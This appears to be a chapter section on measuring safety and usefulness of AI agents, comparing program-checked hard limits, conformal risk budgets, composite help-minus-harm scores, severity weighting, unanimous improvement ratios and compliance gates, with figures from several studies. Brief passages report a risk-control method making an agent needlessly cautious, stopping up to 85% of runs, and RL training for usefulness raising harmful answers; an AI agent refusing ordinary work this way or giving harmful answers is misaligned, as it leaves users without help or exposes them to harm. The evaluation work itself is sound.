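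Testing can't prove that an agent obeys a hard limit. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks without a violation. A program that checks every result before the user sees it gives stronger assurance. Dixit (2026) built such a check for movie recommendations in *PCN-Rec*. The rules set a minimum share of less popular movies, a maximum share of popular ones and a minimum number of genres. These rules are about variety, but the method would be the same for safety rules.

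An ordinary recommender first picks 80 candidate movies. One AI agent argues for what the user would like, another argues for following the rules, and a language model proposes a list. A conventional program then checks the list against the rules without relying on the language model's description of it. If the list breaks a rule, a fixed procedure tries to build a new one from the same 80 movies.

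Of 943 users, 551 had at least one possible list that met the rules. For those users, 98.5% of the final lists passed, while a single language model without the check never produced a passing list. Average nDCG@10 fell from 0.424 to 0.403. The agents' proposals were probably somewhat worse, and the rules may not have caused the drop, because Dixit gives a reference figure of 0.426 for a simple procedure that follows them.

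Hard limits fail in several ways, most obviously when no list can meet them. In the study, no list drawn from the 80 candidates could meet the rules for the other 392 users, so the system had to return nothing, look at more candidates or relax a rule. The repair procedure also failed to find a passing list for about eight users for whom one existed. Dixit adds that the program can check only rules written in code, and that wrong movie data leads to wrong decisions. With the falsified stock data described earlier, the same kind of check would have approved Tesla for a cautious investor.

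A limit can also be too strict, like the rule filter that removed risky tools some tasks needed. Or it can apply to the wrong unit, like a cap on each purchase when the danger is total spending.

A risk budget accepts that some failures will happen and controls how many. Conformal risk control does this by setting a threshold from past cases, and Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to whole runs of an agent. Each step gets a risk score from 0 to 1, for instance because a search found weak evidence or a tool returned an error. The score for the run is

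$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$$

so three steps with risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.32. If the score is above a threshold, the agent stops, searches again or asks a person.

To set the threshold, a developer collects past runs and checks which ones really failed. The method then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{failed runs below the threshold}}{n + 1} \le \text{budget}$$

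where $n$ is the number of past runs. With 99 past runs and a budget of 8%, the threshold may let through at most seven failures. If future runs come from the same mix as past ones, the expected rate of accepted failures stays within the budget.

Scoring the whole run led to far fewer accepted failures in a question-answering test with a budget of 8%. After retrieval got harder, the full method, which scores the whole run, accepted failures in 1.0% of runs, compared with 12.2% for a version that judged only the final answer. The two intervened about equally often, in 58% and 59% of runs respectively.

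The budget counts failures as a share of all runs, including those the agent stopped. Suppose an agent stops 85 runs out of 100 and 8 of the other 15 fail. It meets an 8% budget, even though it failed more than half of the runs it completed. Anyone who uses this method should therefore also report the failure rate among completed runs.

A budget can also make an agent needlessly cautious. In five of Opoku and Banahene's tests, the method intervened in 58% to 90% of runs. In one stress test, it stopped or redirected 85% of runs, and accepted failures were 0.3%, far below the 8% allowed.

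The guarantee weakens when conditions change, for example because a tool starts returning different data. Opoku and Banahene estimate an extra margin to allow for such changes. In their check, the median margin after the change was 0.675. Adding this to a budget of 0.08 gives a ceiling on accepted failures of about 76%, which is too high to offer much assurance, even though the measured rate was 0.3%.

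Even with the budget, someone has to set a weight. Many thresholds can satisfy the budget, and Opoku and Banahene choose among them by minimizing the failure rate plus η times the intervention rate. The weight η expresses how bad an interruption is compared with a failure. The budget limits the effect of this choice, since no value of η can select a threshold that exceeded the budget on past runs.

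For an agent that handles money, a developer could use all three. A hard limit suits irreversible actions that a program can recognize, such as sending money to an unknown account. A budget suits frequent mistakes that people can fix, such as ordering the wrong size. The developer can then use a loss weight, or better, a break-even weight, to compare the quality of the remaining agents' recommendations.

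## Does one combined score hide what separate scores would show?

A penalty weight combines usefulness and harm into one number, called a composite score. This always loses information, because many different pairs of scores give the same total. The loss matters in practice only if the missing information would have changed someone's decision.

### Why people combine scores

A developer who can release only one version of an agent has to rank the candidates, and two separate scores may not be enough to do that. In the 2021 Health Misinformation Track, for example, each run got a help score and a harm score. Clarke and colleagues explain that if two runs are equally helpful, the less harmful one is better. But that rule can't rank two runs when one is both more helpful and more harmful. For their results tables, they sorted the runs by help minus harm.

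*Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2014) proves that this dependence on weights has no technical fix. Suppose a rule ranks system X above system Y although Y is better on one measure. A composite score with enough weight on that measure would rank Y first, so the rule's ranking depends on an implicit choice of weights. X ranks above Y at every weighting only if X is at least as good on all measures.

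Treating the remaining pairs as ties doesn't produce a consistent ranking. If X scores 0.50 on both measures, Y scores 0.60 and 0.40, and Z scores 0.45 on both, then X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, yet X beats Z on both measures. A complete ranking therefore needs weights.

A manager who looks at two scores and picks the more helpful but more harmful system has implicitly decided how much harm the extra help is worth. A composite score at least makes that judgment explicit, so others can challenge it. It can also draw attention to a balanced system. Among the 41 automatic runs of 2021, the University of Geneva's all_use_sup_cre ranked seventh for help and eleventh for low harm, but second on help minus harm.

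Training gives a further reason to combine scores, since most training methods adjust a model to raise a single number.

### Help minus harm in the health track

The three best automatic runs of 2021 have almost the same composite score. The last column uses unrounded scores, so it can differ slightly from the other two.

| Run | Help | Harm | Help minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| mt5 | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
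| all_use_sup_cre | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
| WatSAE-BM25 | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| watgoog | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| baselineBM25 | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |

Compared with the plain keyword baseline, mt5 raised harm by 6%, while all_use_sup_cre cut it by a third. Someone choosing a search engine for patients would want to know about this difference, but the combined score hides it. The combined score also ranks watgoog above the baseline, even though watgoog found almost nothing helpful.

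The mt5 run scores 0.058 higher than all_use_sup_cre on both help and harm, so the two runs tie when the measures are weighted equally, as they are in help minus harm. If harm counts double, all_use_sup_cre scores −0.053 and mt5 scores −0.111. The third run, WatSAE-BM25, doesn't come first at any weight, although neither of the other two beats it on both measures.

Published figures for these runs vary a little. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, report a help score of 0.136 for their best run, Run 7, and NIST's *Runs* confirms that this is all_use_sup_cre. NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* gives mt5 a help score of 0.203 instead of 0.195, probably because NIST averaged help over all 35 judged topics, while Clarke and colleagues left out the three with no harmful pages. With NIST's scores for both runs, mt5 leads by 0.010 instead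 of 0.001, and the break-even weight rises to about 1.2. The near-tie therefore depends on those three topics, but the difference in harm remains.

### Many small violations or a few disasters

A composite can also conceal differences within safety. Rabanser and colleagues give each task on which an agent breaks a rule a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. Their safety score is

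$$\text{safety} = 1 - \text{share of tasks with a violation} \times \text{mean severity of those tasks}$$

Suppose one agent commits minor violations in 10% of its tasks, and another commits severe ones in 2.5%.

| | Minor violations | Severe violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10% | 2.5% |
| Mean severity | 0.25 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Safety score | 0.975 | 0.975 |
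| Tasks with severity of 0.5 or more | 0% | 2.5% |

In the product, one severe violation counts the same as four minor ones. That may be reasonable if "minor" means a rude reply and "severe" means a wrong refund, but it is hardly reasonable if "severe" means a deleted customer database.

Rabanser and colleagues credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). But Kaplan and Garrick say it is misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a list of what can happen, how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. From this list they draw a curve that shows the probability of damage at or above each level. The last row of the table gives that probability for one level. They consider even a single curve insufficient, since the probabilities are themselves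 uncertain. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* accepts expected damage as a precise measure of risk for a given set of events, but notes that it doesn't show how much comes from probability and how much from consequences.

The reliability paper avoids part of this problem. Its overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues argue that averaging would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. If safety were a fourth equal part, that agent would lose only 0.0025 points. They treat safety as a hard constraint and report the frequency and severity of violations separately. Those two figures distinguish the agents in the table, which the safety score can't do.

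### Training search agents for usefulness alone

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training models only for usefulness. The researchers rewarded small open models, which could search Wikipedia before answering, for correct answers to trivia questions. They then gave the models harmful requests from several test sets, including the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. PPO and GRPO are two common reinforcement learning methods.

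| System | Harmful answers, RRB | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Correct answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search agent before training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Trained for correct answers, PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Trained for correct answers, GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 54.7% |
| Trained with SafeSearch, PPO | 2.2% | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Training for usefulness with PPO made the agent more harmful, and the same happened with a smaller model, whose harmful answers on RRB rose from 39.8% to 51.4%. With GRPO, the agent gave fewer harmful answers than before training and almost as many correct ones as the PPO agent. Zhan and colleagues conclude that training for usefulness increases the risk, but their own GRPO result is evidence against this. The effect on safety is unpredictable when the training target leaves out harm, so an evaluator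 has to measure harm separately to find out whether it rose or fell.

The remedy in *SafeSearch* is also a combined score. The agent still earns a point for each correct trivia answer. On harmful requests, it loses 1.5 points for an unsafe answer and earns 1 to 4 points for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The score also rewards safe search queries and penalizes unsafe ones. For the 7B model, this cut harmful answers by more than 90% with no loss of correct ones. The smaller model improved less, and it still gave harmful answers to 49% of deliberately deceptive requests.

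Zhan and colleagues published their weights, so readers can calculate which risks the combined score rewards. Suppose an agent can give a bare refusal for 1 point, or try a very helpful answer that earns 4 points if it is safe and loses 1.5 if it is unsafe. If the probability of an unsafe answer is $p$, the attempt earns $4(1-p) - 1.5p$ points on average, which is more than 1 when $p$ is below about 55%. Few people would accept a risk that high for a question about kidnapping. The 7B agent still rarely gave unsafe answers, presumably because it learned to give safe answers that were also helpful.

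A term's weight may also be a poor guide to its influence. The term for search queries had a weight of only 0.01, but removing it raised the rate of harmful answers on RRB from 2.2% to 8.9%. Removing the reward for helpfulness barely changed the harmful rate on RRB but lowered the average helpfulness of safe answers from 2.69 to 1.81. A single safety score would not have shown that loss, which Zhan and colleagues noticed because they reported the parts of their composite training reward separately.

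### Systems that no other system beats

Evaluators have several alternatives to a plain sum. To compare these alternatives, suppose three agents each recommend one product for each of four tasks. A judge grades each product's usefulness from 0 to 3 and its safety from 0 (dangerous) to 3 (harmless). Each table cell gives the usefulness grade first.

| Task | Agent J | Agent K | Agent L |
|---|---|---|---|
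| 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Mean usefulness | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Mean safety | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Sum of the means | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.00 |

The sum gives J and K the same score, although J recommended a dangerous product on task 4.

The simplest alternative is to discard a system if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining systems are called non-dominated. This requires no weights, and the winner under any positive weights will be among the remaining systems. Here, all three agents remain, so the method doesn't help choose between them.

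Comparing the two means separately keeps L in consideration. No weighted sum of them would put L first, but L is the only agent with at least 2.5 on both, so somebody who needs that minimum on each measure should choose it.

In the 2021 health track, this method would reduce the 41 automatic runs to 12. One of the 12 is watgoog, because no automatic run had less harm. If the 30 manual runs are included, only four runs remain, and watgoog is still one of them. A system can always stay in the set by doing extremely well on one measure, so an evaluator also needs to set a minimum for usefulness. The set tends to grow as measures are added, because a system can stay in by being best on any of them.

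### Counting unanimous improvements

The Unanimous Improvement Ratio, or UIR, compares two systems task by task instead of by their averages. Amigó and colleagues define it as

$$\text{UIR}(a,b) = \frac{\text{tasks where } a \ge b \text{ on every measure} - \text{tasks where } b \ge a \text{ on every measure}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

When the systems tie on every measure, the task counts once for each and cancels out. A task counts for neither system if each wins on a different measure.

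J is at least as good as K on both measures in tasks 1 to 3, and K is at least as good as J in task 4. The UIR of J over K is therefore (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.50. The UIR is 0.75 for J over L and 0.25 for K over L. J is clearly the best by this method because UIR ignores the size of each difference. This is a serious drawback for safety, since J's dangerous recommendation counts no more than K's slightly less useful product on task 1.

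UIR is more useful for checking whether a composite's ranking depends on its weights. Amigó and colleagues tried it on programs that take web pages about people with the same name and group them by person. Two measures score the grouping. One falls when a group mixes pages about different people, and the other when one person's pages are split across several groups. The usual composite of the two is F, a weighted harmonic mean.

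Of 153 pairs of systems, only 28 had the same winner at every weighting of the two measures. The average difference in F was 0.12 for those pairs and 0.13 for the other 125, so a large gain in F didn't mean that the winner was robust. In 89 pairs, one measure got significantly better while the other got significantly worse. Their average difference in F was 0.15, larger than the 0.11 for pairs in which the improvement was consistent. At least in this task, the combined score often rose as much when one measure improved at the other's expense as when the improvement was genuine.

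The same system had the higher F on all three test collections for only 18% of system pairs. The size of the difference in F was a poor predictor of which results would hold across collections, and UIR was a much better one.

Amigó and colleagues suggest treating a UIR of at least 0.25 as robust. About 30% of pairs met this threshold, and F at equal weights agreed with UIR on 94% of those. But they chose the threshold for grouping web pages, so evaluating agents may require a different one. UIR also can't produce a complete ranking. They intend it to accompany a composite score, as a significance test does.

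*An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) uses UIR to judge metrics rather than systems. Across all pairs of systems, it checks whether a larger difference on the metric being judged goes with a higher UIR over a set of reference metrics. An evaluator could test a proposed composite score for agents the same way before adopting it.

### Combining the grades of each item

In *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings*, Maistro, Lima and colleagues (2021) combine each item's grades before scoring the list. They object to scoring relevance and correctness separately and averaging the results, because the best order for relevance may not be the best for correctness, and then no list can get a perfect average.

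Their method treats an item's grades as a point on a graph and ranks items by their distance from the best possible point. An item never ranks below another if it is at least as good on every aspect. Items at the same distance get the same combined grade, and the evaluator applies an ordinary metric such as nDCG to the combined grades. In tests on 425 runs from ten TREC tracks, the method distinguished between more pairs of systems than earlier methods did, though this doesn't show that it put them in the right order.

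In the example, the best point is 3, 3. Products with grades of 3, 3 have a distance of 0, those with 2, 3 or 3, 2 have a distance of 1, and the dangerous product has a distance of 3. The evaluator must now choose a number for each distance, and this choice can change the winner:

| Grades for distances 0, 1 and 3 | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
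| 5, 4, 0 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

All three sets of grades put the items in the same order, but J wins under the first set, J and K tie under the second, and K wins under the third.

The choice of distance measure also affects the ranking. Suppose relevance and correctness both run from 0 to 3. A highly relevant but false page has grades of 3 and 0, and a slightly relevant, partly correct page has grades of 1 and 1.5. The straight-line distance to the best point is 3 for the false page and 2.5 for the other, so the false page ranks lower. Adding the two shortfalls instead gives 3 and 3.5, so the false page ranks higher. If we double the scale for correctness, the sums become 6 and 5, and the false page ranks lower again.

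The method still has weights, but they are in the spacing of the grades and the choice of distance, where readers are less likely to notice them. Its advantage is that it combines usefulness and safety for each item before averaging over tasks. This means that a harmless product on one task and an item that is both useful and dangerous on another can't look like two ordinary results, although a good score on one task can still offset a bad score on another in the average.

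### A safety gate before the quality score

With a gate, the evaluator checks safety first and scores quality only for systems that pass. If an agent must never recommend a product with a safety grade of 0, J fails, and K beats L by 5.25 to 5.00. The result depends on which rule the evaluator chooses. If an agent fails for recommending any product with a safety grade below 3, only K passes. If the gate requires only a mean safety of 2, all three pass and J ties with K again.

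*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compliance gate to evaluate AI investment advisors. Simulated investors talk to each advisor and trade funds at historical Chinese market prices. An advisor that breaks the compliance rules, for example by guaranteeing returns, gets a total score of 0. Every other advisor gets a weighted sum of three scores: how well its investors did, how much business it brought in, and how accurate and personalized its advice was.

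Every advisor passed the gate, so it didn't affect the ranking. All of them may have been safe, or the gate may not have been strict enough to tell them apart. It relies on a language model whose compliance ratings agreed with experts' ratings at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.98. A gate can also be too sensitive. If a single violation means failure, an advisor that breaks a rule in one message per thousand has a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000 messages, and a much smaller chance of failing a shorter one.

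Once a system has passed, the remaining sum has the usual problems:

| Advisor | Investor outcomes | Business value | Advice content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 50.2 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 50.8 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
| Personalized rules | 64.9 | 50.3 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Fin-R1 | 58.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Neutral information | 61.0 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 54.0 |

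Fin-R1, a model built for finance, had the worst investor outcomes of all eight advisors and the best business value. Its combined score is higher than that of a simple program that gives neutral information, even though investors did better with the program. A bank might accept this trade-off, but an investor shouldn't, and the combined score alone would hide it.

Gong and colleagues also published the separate scores, so an investor, for example, can drop business value and recalculate the total. The totals in the table fit weights of 0.7 for investor outcomes, 0.2 for business value and 0.1 for content. The simple program with personalized rules has the best investor outcomes, but DeepSeek V4 has a higher total whenever content gets more than about 2% of the weight and the other two stay in the same proportion to each other. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stayed first and second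 under the other weightings that Gong and colleagues tried. For this comparison, the combined score is a fair summary for anyone who cares at all about the content of the advice.

### Selective reporting and unranked pairs

Publishing only separate scores lets a developer advertise whichever one looks best. In the health track, two automatic runs could each be advertised as the best, watgoog for doing the least harm of all 71 runs and mdt5 for giving the most help of the 41 automatic ones. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve reliability metrics. If twelve metrics were independent, an agent only as good as its rival would still beat it on at least one more than 99.9% of the time. A developer could also report only that an agent sees fewer risky tools, without saying how many of those tools it needed.

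Composite scores don't prevent selective reporting, since a developer can try several sets of weights and publish the most flattering result. Whether they report separate scores or a composite, evaluators should choose the measures and any weights before they see the results, and then publish every score. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then calculate another total or the break-even weight.

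Separate scores also leave many pairs of systems unranked. A manager can discuss each trade-off among three systems, but doing so for 41 runs is impractical. Some pairs should stay unranked, because people who value help and harm differently can reasonably disagree about which system is better. Ranking mt5 above all_use_sup_cre, or the reverse, would hide that disagreement.

When a contest needs a winner, separate measures can support the choice. In a later contest on grouping web pages, Amigó and colleagues found three systems with almost the same F scores (0.82, 0.81 and 0.81). For each entry, they then looked for the system that improved on it most consistently. This was the first of the three for ten entries, and each of the others for only one. The combined score narrowed the field to three, and the task-by-task comparison gave a reason to prefer the first.
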